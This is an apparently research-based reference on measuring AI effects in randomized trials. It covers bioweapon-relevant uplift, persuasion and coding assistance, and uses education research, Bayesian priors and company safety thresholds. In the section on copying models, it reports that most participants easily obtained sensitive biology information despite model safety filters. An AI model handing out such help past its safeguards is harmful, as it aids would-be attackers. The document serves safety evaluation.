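| Programming exam, no AI allowed | Maier and colleagues | In some studies | −0.06 SD (−0.36 to 0.24) |

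## Does education's record carry over to AI trials?

Education's record is more useful for warning AI evaluators about measurement problems than for predicting effect sizes. Small samples, narrow tests and early measurement distort results in both fields. But an AI model does not lose quality when a million people use it, and it may be out of date by the time a trial's results appear. The users who matter most for safety may also differ greatly from the average participant.

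### What the two fields have in common

AI trials often repeat the design choices that made education's early effects large, such as measuring an outcome very close to what the treatment supplies. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Students with AI named the correct disease 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The adjusted odds ratio of 7.0 (95% interval 3.8 to 14.4) is about 1.1 SD, more than twice the 90th percentile of effects in Kraft's education trials. On one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the AI group and nobody in the control group chose the right answer. A written case contains the facts the model needs, and the answer is a name the model can supply. Bloom's students similarly took tests that covered only what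 their tutors had just taught.

However, a written test does not guarantee a large effect. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 people without medical training on ten medical scenarios. According to a summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, later revised), people with AI were no better than the control group at deciding what to do and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The models did well alone, but people gave them incomplete information and had trouble using the models' suggestions. The same summary describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which AI did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians.

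Like Bloom's experiments, most persuasion trials measure the effect straight after the treatment. Samples are often small and rarely representative. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had more than 1,000 participants, and most teams recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. Statistically significant results from small trials exaggerate the effect for mathematical reasons that apply to AI as much as to tutoring.

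Forecasts of AI's effects have also been too high. Hong and colleagues report that before the Active Site trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core laboratory tasks without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, 5% to 7% of each group completed them. The trial's interval excludes the predicted gain of 15 percentage points, but not the predicted risk ratio of 2.25. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the tasks were, though their estimate of how much AI multiplies the success rate may have been closer.

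Selective publication may work differently in AI than in education, where the missing results are mostly failures. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 AI studies, for commercial or security reasons. A security review is most likely to hold back a result that shows serious danger, so the public record of uplift trials could understate the effects, though outsiders cannot check whether it does.

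### Copying a model does not weaken it

Tutoring lost much of its effect as programmes grew, partly because districts struggled to find tutors and schedule sessions. A company that releases an AI model avoids these problems because every user gets the same model. If poor delivery caused most of the decline in education programmes' effects at scale, AI's effects should shrink less as use grows.

People still have to use the model, and some barely do. Over eight weeks, members of Active Site's AI group used anywhere from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), even though the trial paid them by the hour and gave them four hours of AI training, neither of which the public gets. Suppose using an AI tutor raises scores by 0.30 SD. If 90% of the AI group in a trial use it, the effect of offering it is 0.27 SD. If 30% of pupils use it after a national release, that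 effect falls to 0.09 SD, although the tutor is just as good.

The released version of a model may also help an attacker less than the version in the trial. Active Site's participants used models without the usual safety filters. But in Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based biology tasks, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so the filters of the time may not have made much difference.

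The possibility that effects shrink at scale therefore remains a concern for AI meant to help millions of people learn or work, and for estimates of how far AI could shift a whole electorate. It matters much less for misuse, because a determined attacker gets the same help from a model whether or not other people ignore it.

### Models that change during and after a trial

The treatment in an AI trial can change before the trial ends. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that, while the team was planning an experiment, a public model began refusing more requests even though its name stayed the same. Paskov and colleagues rate such changes as the problem with the least precedent in other kinds of trial. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants get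 the update before others, the AI group is no longer all receiving the same treatment.

Researchers sometimes deliberately add newer models during a trial to keep it realistic. Active Site's AI group got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, and only 11% of participants used it. Both trials therefore mostly measured the effects of the older models.

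By the end of 2026, the models that Active Site's participants used for most of the trial were about a year and a half old. How much the result understates the help from newer models depends on what held the participants back. Better models could correct the wrong advice about DNA fragments that hampered molecular cloning, and Hong and colleagues point to a newer biology system, Biomni Lab, that makes fewer such errors. A better model would do less for a novice with unsteady hands. In persuasion, where the text is the whole treatment, the newer version of GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive than one from seven months earlier.

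Trends in average effects over time are hard to interpret. Average effects in tutoring trials fell over two decades, plausibly because research methods became stricter. In AI trials, stricter methods would lower the estimates while better models would raise them. If the average stays flat, the models may have stopped becoming more helpful, or the two changes may have cancelled out.

Repeating a trial for each new model is rarely practical, since researchers would have to recruit a new group of people. In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site study, notes that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on each model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but most of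 the cost was fixed, so testing an extra model would have added little to it. The proposal depends on companies being able to tighten safeguards after release, which they cannot do once people have downloaded a model.

### Do trials understate what AI can do for a determined user?

Skill with AI changes too. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that safety studies often conflate how well people use AI today with how well they would use the same model after a few more years of practice. A trial measures current skill, but a decision to release a model may depend on how well people could use it later.

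Trials probably understate what a skilled and determined person could achieve. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, and may not know that they can send it photographs of an experiment. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the training had covered image tools. The rules also barred participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions, which an attacker would be free to do. Most people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, whereas an attacker would care a great deal about succeeding.

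The available data do not confirm that better use would have helped. Among Active Site's AI users, the odds ratio for success at cell culture was 1.39 for heavier use (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images (0.59 to 1.52). Both intervals are consistent with either benefit or harm. Participants also chose how much to use the AI, and someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to upload images. The figures therefore cannot show what would have happened if everyone had used the models well. A better test would randomly assign some AI users to several weeks of training and others to a few hours.

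The measured effect also shrinks when people in the control group use AI. Four of Active Site's 76 controls admitted occasional use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending participants locked-down laptops and keeping the two groups apart to prevent this, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay. Bonuses make participants try harder, as an attacker would, but they also give controls a reason to cheat.

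Keeping the groups apart creates its own risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that one person can contaminate a shared laboratory hood and ruin other people's samples. Active Site's two groups worked in separate spaces, so such an accident could have harmed one group's results but not the other's. Education trials have a similar problem when a whole school has a bad year.

Other features of these trials make novices look closer to a working weapon than they are. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and returned sequencing results within a day. An attacker would have to arrange all of this and then join the separate steps into one project. Active Site also simplified the cloning task. These conveniences raise success in both groups, so it is unclear whether they increase or reduce the difference AI makes. For example, AI might help a great deal with ordering materials,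 or not at all.

Righetti concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. Based on the evidence, they probably underestimate how much a practised, motivated person gains from a given model, but overestimate how often novices would complete a whole project.

### When a few successes matter more than the average

A school district cares about its average pupil, but a single successful attack could be a catastrophe. A small change in average performance can come with a large change in the number of people who reach a very high level.

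Suppose performance follows a normal distribution, the standard bell curve, and a dangerous task requires a level some number of standard deviations above the average. Write Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If AI raises everyone's performance by the same amount, then:

share above the required level = 1 − Φ(required level − gain from AI)

A gain of 0.2 SD raises the share of people above 2 SD from 2.3% to 3.6%, or about 1.6-fold. It raises the share above 4 SD about 2.3-fold, from 32 to 72 people in a million. The multiple is larger at higher cut-offs because there are more people just below the cut-off for each person already above it.

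An effect of 0.2 SD is thus "small" on Cohen's scale but would more than double the number of people capable of the hardest tasks. This is the best argument against judging uplift trials by education's benchmarks, but it holds only if everyone gains equally. The table compares equal gains with two other cases.

| Effect of AI | Average gain | Share above 2 SD | People above 4 SD, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
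| No AI | None | 2.3% | 32 |
| Everyone gains 0.2 SD | 0.2 SD | 3.6% | 72 |
| Only people within 1 SD of the average gain, by 0.29 SD each | 0.2 SD | 2.3% | 32 |
| Results spread out by 10% around the same average | None | 3.5% | about 140 |

If only the middle gains, the average rises by the same 0.2 SD, but no more people reach even 2 SD than before. Something like this happened in Nashville, where tutoring helped pupils in the middle of the range but not those at the top. In the last row, AI helps strong performers and misleads weak ones. A trial would show no average effect, even though the number of people above 4 SD had more than quadrupled.

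No realistic trial would be large enough to measure these differences directly. Detecting the rise from 32 to 72 in a million with 80% power would take about 490,000 people per group, compared with 390 for the average gain of 0.2 SD. Researchers have to infer what happens at the extreme from ordinary participants by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, and that assumption is least reliable far from the average. They can at least check whether AI widens or narrows the spread of scores, and whether the strongest participants gain as much as the rest.

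Evaluators do not always report results in a way that allows such checks. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe a study led by Amazon researchers in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One of their criteria concerns how often a model's users would succeed in producing and deploying a weapon. But they calculate uplift by comparing the groups' average scores, which can stay almost unchanged while a few plans become much better. On that measure, they confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks, although some plans written with the model's help received expert-level ratings for their instructions.

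A small trial by the AI company Reflection has the same problem. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. False names hid which model each person had, which should have reduced the influence of their expectations. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions the small sample and a "significant outlier", and concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. If the outlier was an unusually good plan, it may be the trial's most important result.

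### Which lessons apply to which trials

| Lesson from education | Uplift trials | Persuasion trials | Assistance trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant results from small samples are too large | Applies strongly, since most trials are small | Applies little to the largest trials | Applies to small trials |
| Effects are larger on outcomes close to the treatment | Applies: written plans against laboratory work | Applies: opinions against most actions | Applies: lines of code against released software |
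| Effects measured at once may not last | Matters if the user could lose access to the model | Applies | Matters for learning, less for work done with AI |
| Effects fall as programmes grow | Applies little to a few determined users | Applies, since most people pay less attention than paid participants | Applies where people can ignore the tool |
| The average effect is the one that matters | Often false | True for elections, less so for recruiting a few extremists | Usually true |

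Education's typical effect of 0.10 SD transfers least well to cases like the British persuasion trial, which found an average effect of 0.43 SD. That trial had tens of thousands of participants, so small samples cannot explain why its effect was so much larger. The 0.10 SD figure is a more plausible guide when the outcome is far removed from what the model produces. For example, the eight-week field experiment on political views found little effect, and the five laboratory tasks in the Active Site trial averaged 0.18 SD, with wide uncertainty.

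Almost every lesson from education is a reason to expect smaller effects than the first trials reported. But newer models, more practised users and unequal gains could all make the danger greater than a past uplift trial suggests. An evaluator who applied only education's corrections would usually err by underestimating the danger.

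## How should the expected effect of a new trial be set?

An evaluator can base a prior on forecasts, earlier trial results, or both. Forecasters usually overestimate effects, and AI trial results go out of date as models improve. A prior therefore needs to be adjusted down for optimism and kept wide enough for a new trial to change the evaluator's mind.

### Forecasts of two AI trials

Before the results of Active Site's laboratory trial were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

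| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 people, median forecast | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Assumption of the trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists were furthest off, with biosecurity experts in between. The order changes if one looks at the effect of AI as a ratio. The virologists expected far too many novices to succeed, but their medians imply a risk ratio of 1.3, which is the closest of the forecasts to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated from all five tasks. (Dividing one median by another may not give the ratio that a typical virologist had in mind.)

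The groups were small, and none of the differences between them reached P < 0.05. There is also little evidence elsewhere that superforecasters are more accurate than specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two on 38 near-term questions and found them equally accurate overall.

Becker and colleagues collected forecasts for METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers, and paid experts more for accurate answers. On average, 34 economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers predicted 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

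Earlier trials would also have misled an evaluator. Becker and colleagues list two experiments in which AI sped up assigned programming tasks by 21% and 56%, and field studies in which it raised output by 14% to 51%. They chose highly skilled developers partly because few studies had covered them, so the closest earlier results came from different kinds of people and work.

Both sets of forecasts were too optimistic about AI's help, but two trials are weak evidence that forecasters usually are. If forecasters were as likely to guess too low as too high, they would guess too high on both trials a quarter of the time. Asking more people about the same trial adds less evidence than it seems to, because they share much of the same information and tend to err in the same direction. Forecasters have also underestimated AI. Parry and colleagues point out that models' scores on standard tests have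 risen faster than most forecasters expected.

### Forecasts of other trials

Social science has a much longer record of forecasts. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, though the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

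The size of the overestimate varies widely. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, examined five studies with 640 forecasters. In one, the forecasters expected the average "nudge", a small change in how a choice is presented, to raise uptake of a behaviour by 4.98 percentage points, but the actual increase was 1.61. In another, they expected text messages to raise flu vaccination by 4.5 points, and the increase was 2.1. In a third, they expected 53 schemes at a chain of gyms to add an average of 2.5 visits a week per member, but the schemes added about one visit every six weeks. In these three studies, predicting "no effect" every time gave a smaller average squared error than the scientists' predictions.

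Averaging several forecasts helps if people disagree, but not if they all make the same mistake. In the vaccination study, the average squared error was 64, and the shared overestimate of 2.4 points accounts for only about 6 of that (2.4 squared). Averaging would have removed much of the rest. In the gym study, the shared overestimate accounts for 5.4 of the average squared error of 6.0, so averaging would have changed almost nothing.

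Averaging several people's forecasts is still worthwhile. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) found that the average of 208 academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. The Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that collected the 53,298 forecasts, advises researchers to pool even a small number of forecasts, adjust the result towards realistic benchmarks and give more weight to people who have been accurate before.

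Halving the expected effect is a reasonable default. It would have roughly corrected the vaccination forecasts but left the other two averages too high. Halving a risk ratio on a logarithmic scale means taking its square root, so the 77 forecasters' 2.25 becomes 1.5. The same correction would have reduced the machine-learning experts' forecast of a 38% time saving to about 21%, when the measured effect was a slowdown.

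More information doesn't always correct forecasters' optimism. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports that forecasters still overestimated the effect after learning that a pilot had found none. The answer format can also raise forecasts. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) found that people gave higher forecasts when the response slider covered a wider range.

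AI models can now make such forecasts. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD when the average effect in the other papers was used as the forecast. In an older collection of development studies, pooling similar studies to predict the next result gave a median error of 0.093 SD, but the two collections are too different for a strict comparison.

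The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 75% to 83% of them. The trials were mostly in economics and had detailed plans, which may have made them unusually easy to forecast. An uplift trial of a new AI system is probably harder to forecast, because the forecasting model's training data may contain nothing about that system.

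### Choosing the earlier trials

The reference class should match the new trial on its outcome before anything else. For novices using mid-2025 models, the risk ratio was about 3.6 on the computer-based problems of Zhang and colleagues but 1.42 for a typical laboratory task. If 6.6% of the control group will succeed in a new laboratory trial, a planner who expects a ratio of 3.6 and wants 80% power will recruit about 65 people per group, but the trial will need about 1,500 per group if the true ratio is 1.42.

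The most important feature to match between earlier trials and the new one is the outcome, followed by the control group, the participants' skill and the model generation. Few earlier trials will match on all of these. A few close matches usually give a better estimate of the centre of the prior, while a larger set of looser matches shows how much results vary between trials. In either set, trials whose researchers committed in advance to publishing any result deserve extra weight.

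The expected effect should be centred on the average effect in the reference class, with more weight on precise trials. The spread is easier to get wrong, because it should cover the plausible effects in the next trial, and a confidence interval for the average of many trials is too narrow for that. For the programming studies that Maier and colleagues pooled, the plausible range for a new study was about four times as wide as the confidence interval for the average.

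The raw spread of past results is too wide, because it includes the luck of each trial. A rough correction subtracts that luck:

spread of true effects ≈ √(variance of past results − average squared standard error)

Suppose past results have a standard deviation of 0.35 SD and each trial had a standard error of 0.25 SD. The spread of the true effects is then about √(0.1225 − 0.0625), or 0.24 SD. With only three or four past trials, this estimate is very unreliable, and it is safer to use the spread from a larger collection of trials.

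That spread is often large. In a database of 635 papers on development programmes, a typical result differed from the average of similar studies by almost 100% (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). If earlier studies averaged 0.5 SD, the next result would be as likely to fall outside the range from 0 to 1 SD as inside it. If results follow a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.74 SD, though part of that spread is due to chance.

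### Adjusting for what is different

The expected effect should be set lower if the new trial measures something further from what the AI supplies, has a stronger control group or measures the outcome later. GPT-4o's effect on opinions was about a third as large when the control group read a written message, and about 40% as large when measured a month later.

An evaluator can multiply such corrections together for a first guess, but they may interact. Applying these two to GPT-4o's original 8.8 points gives an expected effect of about 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the delayed difference between the conversation and the message directly and found 0.2 points, because the message's effect lasted better than the conversation's. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule out 1 point. Even so, one trial with the right control group and the right delay is a better basis for a prior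 than several corrections multiplied together.

There is no good multiplier for adjusting earlier results to newer models. Better models should usually help more, but how much more is hard to guess. METR's first developer experiment found a slowdown, and its second, begun later the same year, found an apparent time saving. It therefore makes sense to move the prior's centre up a little and widen its spread a lot.

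For a trial with no close precedent, Gelman and colleagues suggest starting with the effect on someone for whom the treatment works as intended. They assume that effects among people who respond range from about zero to that value and average half of it. By default, they assume that half of people do not respond. The expected average effect is then a quarter of the starting value, so if a skilled user of AI would gain 0.8 SD, the prior is centred on 0.2 SD. In marketing, where most people ignore the message, they divide the starting value by 20 instead.

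Part of this reduction accounts for people who ignore the treatment, which a determined attacker would not do. For uplift trials, half of the starting value may therefore be a better guide to what such an attacker gains, and a quarter to what a trial of ordinary volunteers will find.

### Combining the prior with a new result

Once the trial has a result, shrinkage pulls the estimate towards the prior:

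posterior mean = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + squared standard error)

The posterior mean is the updated best estimate, and the prior variance is the square of the prior's standard deviation. The weight w is between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the trial is precise or the prior is wide, which puts the posterior mean close to the trial's result, and it is close to 0 when the trial is noisy or the prior is narrow. The formula assumes that both the prior and the trial's error follow a bell curve.

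For risk ratios, that assumption works better with natural logarithms (ln), on which doubling and halving are equally far from no effect. Suppose a new laboratory trial finds that AI multiplies the success rate by 4, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 10.7. The calculation has four steps:

1. The estimate is ln 4 = 1.386. Its standard error is the width of the interval on the log scale divided by 3.92, or (2.370 − 0.405) ÷ 3.92 = 0.50.
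2. The prior mean is ln 1.42 = 0.351. Hong and colleagues' credible interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, implies a prior standard deviation of 0.32.
3. The weight is w = 0.32² ÷ (0.32² + 0.50²) = 0.29.
4. The posterior mean is 0.351 + 0.29 × (1.386 − 0.351) = 0.65, which converts back to a risk ratio of about 1.9.

A wider prior gives a very different answer. The ranges and probabilities in this table use the posterior standard deviation, which is the standard error multiplied by √w.

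| Prior standard deviation (log scale) | Weight on the new trial | Updated risk ratio | 95% range | Probability that AI at least doubles success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.3 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 3.0 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 83% |

Both rows use the same trial and prior mean. An evaluator could therefore make the model look either moderately or very worrying by choosing the prior's width after seeing the result. Registering predictions in advance would guard against this. Righetti, in the essay for METR, calls such predictions a very useful reference point for the Active Site trial.

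### When a narrow prior hides a real change

The standard deviation of 0.32 describes uncertainty about mid-2025 models on tasks like Active Site's five, and does not account for better models. An evaluator who applies it to a model released in late 2026 gives a true risk ratio of 4 or more a probability of about 1 in 1,600. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the probability is about 1 in 10.

Suppose a new model multiplies success by 4, and every trial measures exactly that effect, with the same standard error as before. Starting from the narrow prior, the updated ratio would take seven trials to reach 3. At one trial every six months, the pace Righetti proposes, the seventh would come three years after the first.

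METR's two experiments show how this could happen. An evaluator might have used the first result, 19% more time with AI (interval 2% to 39%), as the prior for the second. Combining it with the returning developers' 18% time saving would have given a best estimate of about 9% more time. But METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then.

People can also rely too heavily on a single result. After learning the outcome of the Active Site trial, 65 of the forecasters predicted the result of repeating it with 2026 models. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7%, and the middle half of forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%, even though the 5.2% observed in the original trial had a 95% interval from about 2% to 13%. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, which may have narrowed the range.

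To check whether a prior and a result conflict, an evaluator can divide the gap between the estimate and the prior mean by √(prior variance + squared standard error). If the ratio is above about 2, the evaluator should look for what has changed before combining the prior and the result. The ratio is 2.3 for METR's experiments, which would have been a warning. It is only 1.7 for the invented laboratory trial with the narrow prior, so the check can miss a real change when the trial is noisy.

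Widening the bell curve solves part of the problem, but it widens both sides. Raising the standard deviation from 0.32 to 0.8 also raises the prior probability that AI makes novices worse, from 14% to 33%, and nothing in the evidence supports that increase. A mixture of two bell curves avoids this. For example, the mixture could give 80% of the weight to the narrow prior and 20% to a second curve for the possibility that newer models have a larger effect. The second curve could be centred on 3, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale.

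With this mixture, the invented trial's result of 4 gives an updated ratio of about 2.5 and raises the weight on the second possibility from 20% to 45%. A second trial with the same result raises the updated ratio to 3.1. If the first trial had found a ratio of 1.5, the weight on the second possibility would have fallen to 11%. Repeated evidence of a large effect therefore raises the estimate quickly, but a modest result need not count as a sign of one. The 20% is a judgement, and evaluators who disagree about it can report the answer under each of their priors.

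### Suggested priors

The priors below are this reference's judgement for trials that start in late 2026 with leading models. They draw on the evidence in the last column, but nobody has tested them. Each range is meant to contain the true average effect with 95% probability, and a trial's estimate will vary more than that because of chance. The prior for laboratory tasks is the mixture just described. A single bell curve will not reproduce the lopsided ranges.

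| Type of trial | Compared with | Median | 95% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift: novices, written or computer-based biology | Internet without AI | Risk ratio 2.5 | 0.8 to 8 | About 3.6 in Zhang and colleagues; no significant effect in the written trials of 2024 |
| Uplift: novices, laboratory tasks | Internet without AI | Risk ratio 1.5 | 0.8 to 6 | 1.42 in Hong and colleagues; halved forecasts; allowance for newer models |
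| Uplift: biologists with doctorates, written protocols | Internet without AI | 1.7 times the control group's average score | 1.0 to 3 | Ratios of 1.3 to 2.0 in Anthropic's small trials |
| Persuasion: policy opinions, straight after a chat | No persuasion | 10 points | 3 to 18 | 9.4 points on average and 15.9 for the most persuasive set-ups in Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Persuasion: policy opinions, a month later | No persuasion | 4 points | 0 to 9 | 3.2 and 3.8 points in Hackenburg and colleagues |
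| Persuasion: well-known candidates, polarized country | No persuasion | 3 points | −1 to 10 | 1.5 and 3.9 points in the United States; about 10 in Canada and Poland |
| Persuasion: signing a petition or giving money | One-sided text or neutral chat | 5 percentage points | −2 to 20 | Near zero to 10 points in Akbulut and colleagues; 19.7 in Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Persuasion: everyday exposure over several weeks | No persuasion | 0.5 points | −1 to 4 | Little effect in the eight-week field experiment; near zero for campaign contact |
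| Assistance: time on short, set tasks | No AI | 45% less | 75% less to 10% more | 55.8% less in Peng and colleagues; 53% less in Nadgir and colleagues |
| Assistance: time on experts' own large projects | No AI | 20% less | 60% less to 30% more | 19% more in Becker and colleagues; 4% and 18% less in METR's later data, probably understated |
| Assistance: learning, tested without AI | Learning without AI | 0 SD | −0.4 to 0.4 SD | −0.06 SD in Maier and colleagues; a median of 0.10 SD in Kraft's education trials |

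## How large an effect should count as alarming?

An effect should count as alarming when the chance that it is dangerously large is high enough to justify acting. If the harm could be catastrophic, a small chance is enough. The policies of the leading AI companies rarely specify what size of effect would be dangerous or how likely it must be to justify acting.

### Surprising effects and dangerous effects

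A surprising effect is far from what the evaluator expected, while a dangerous effect would do serious harm if it held outside the trial. Suppose AI cuts the time for a short programming task by 85%. The previous section suggested a range from 75% less time to 10% more, so the evaluator should look for a mistake in the trial or a change in the models, but the effect would not be dangerous.

Suppose that 22% of novices complete Active Site's three core laboratory tasks with AI, compared with 6.6% without it. The risk ratio is about 3.3, well inside the suggested range of 0.8 to 6, so the result would not be very surprising. It would still mean that about one in five novices could complete tasks that nearly all of them fail today.

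Results also become less surprising as they are repeated. If three trials in a row find a ratio of 3.3, nobody will be surprised when a fourth does too, but the danger will be just as great. An evaluator who raises the alarm only at surprising results would stop doing so just as the evidence became solid.

### Thresholds in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describe dangerous help with biological and chemical weapons in words, not numbers. This table paraphrases their descriptions.

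| Threshold | Help that counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces a world-leading specialist for a well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, tracked level | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | No generative AI |
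| Google, critical level | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | The tools of 2021 |

A control group with internet search but no AI fits Google's baseline and comes close to OpenAI's. Researchers testing Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would have to give the control group a model from 2023. Fixed baselines like these keep the comparison from changing as everyday tools improve.

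Turning the wording into a trial result is harder. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, points out that OpenAI's threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It does give numbers for automated AI research, where one trigger is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In its biology trials, it has also used a doubling of the control group's score as a provisional warning sign.

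Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the changes made in May included a revised threshold for novel weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The policy may therefore change between the start of a trial and its results, which is another reason to decide in advance what effect size would count as dangerous.

Righetti's essay for METR mentions a gain of 15 percentage points in a future laboratory trial, though only as an example. Such a gain would be easier to interpret now that Active Site's trial has shown how often novices succeed without AI. Starting from that trial's control group rate of 6.6%, it would match the rise to about 22% in the example above. A trial with about 80 people per group, slightly more than Active Site had, would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

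When the evidence is unclear, all three companies have asked whether they can rule out that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule this out, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI later could not rule out that a model had critical cyber capabilities. In a trial, a natural test is whether the confidence interval extends past the dangerous size. By this test, Active Site's main result, with an interval from −10 to 7 points, ruled out a 15-point gain from mid-2025 models, but the Los Alamos pilot, with an interval from −16 to 73, did not. Larger trials give narrower intervals, so this standard gives companies a reason to pay for them.

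### Forecasts of an outbreak

To judge whether a 15-point gain is dangerous, one has to connect success in a laboratory with harm in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the 77 people who had predicted Active Site's results to attempt this. They estimated the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did at least $1 trillion in damage. They also imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Parry and colleagues report these medians:

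| Imagined success with AI | Median probability of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, with 5% succeeding without AI | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift roughly doubled the forecast. The median forecasts rise almost linearly, by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of success. At that rate, a 15-point gain would raise the probability from 0.3% to 0.6%.

Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists all gave higher probabilities of an outbreak when they imagined more novices succeeding, so a much larger effect in a laboratory trial would be a reason for concern. How much the probability would rise is far less certain. In the first survey, the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Nobody can check such forecasts against a record of similar outbreaks, and the same people had greatly overestimated AI's effect in the trial.

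The forecasts also don't show how much risk a single model adds. A trial in which 25% of novices succeeded would suggest that other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, had improved too. The rise from 0.3% to 0.7% includes the risk from all these models, so one company's safeguards might prevent only a small part of it.

An extra 0.4% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of roughly $4 billion. This could be far too low, because an expected loss should use the average forecast, not the median. If a few forecasters put the risk at several percent, the average would be well above the median.

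A real result changed the forecasts less than hypothetical results had. After learning that AI had not raised the success rate in 2025, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### The gap between novices and experts

Another way to decide how large an effect is dangerous is to measure how far AI takes a novice towards an expert's performance. If few people have the skill to make a weapon, that scarcity protects everyone else, and a model that gives many novices the skill removes the protection. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons rests on the same idea, since it concerns specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide.

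share of the gap closed = (novices with AI − novices without AI) ÷ (experts without AI − novices without AI)

On Zhang and colleagues' questions about practical virology, the share of the gap closed is (0.277 − 0.051) ÷ (0.222 − 0.051), or 1.3. Novices with AI closed the whole gap and beat the experts by about a third of it, although the experts had much less time per question. Active Site's laboratory trial had no expert group for comparison. If 60% of experts could complete the three core tasks under the same conditions, a 15-point gain would close about 28% of the gap. The 60% is invented, but a future trial could measure the real figure by including experts.

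The comparison is fair only if experts and novices get the same time, materials and instructions. The choice of expert also matters, since the gap would be very different with a recent graduate than with a leading virologist. If the experts do only slightly better than the novices, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result means little.

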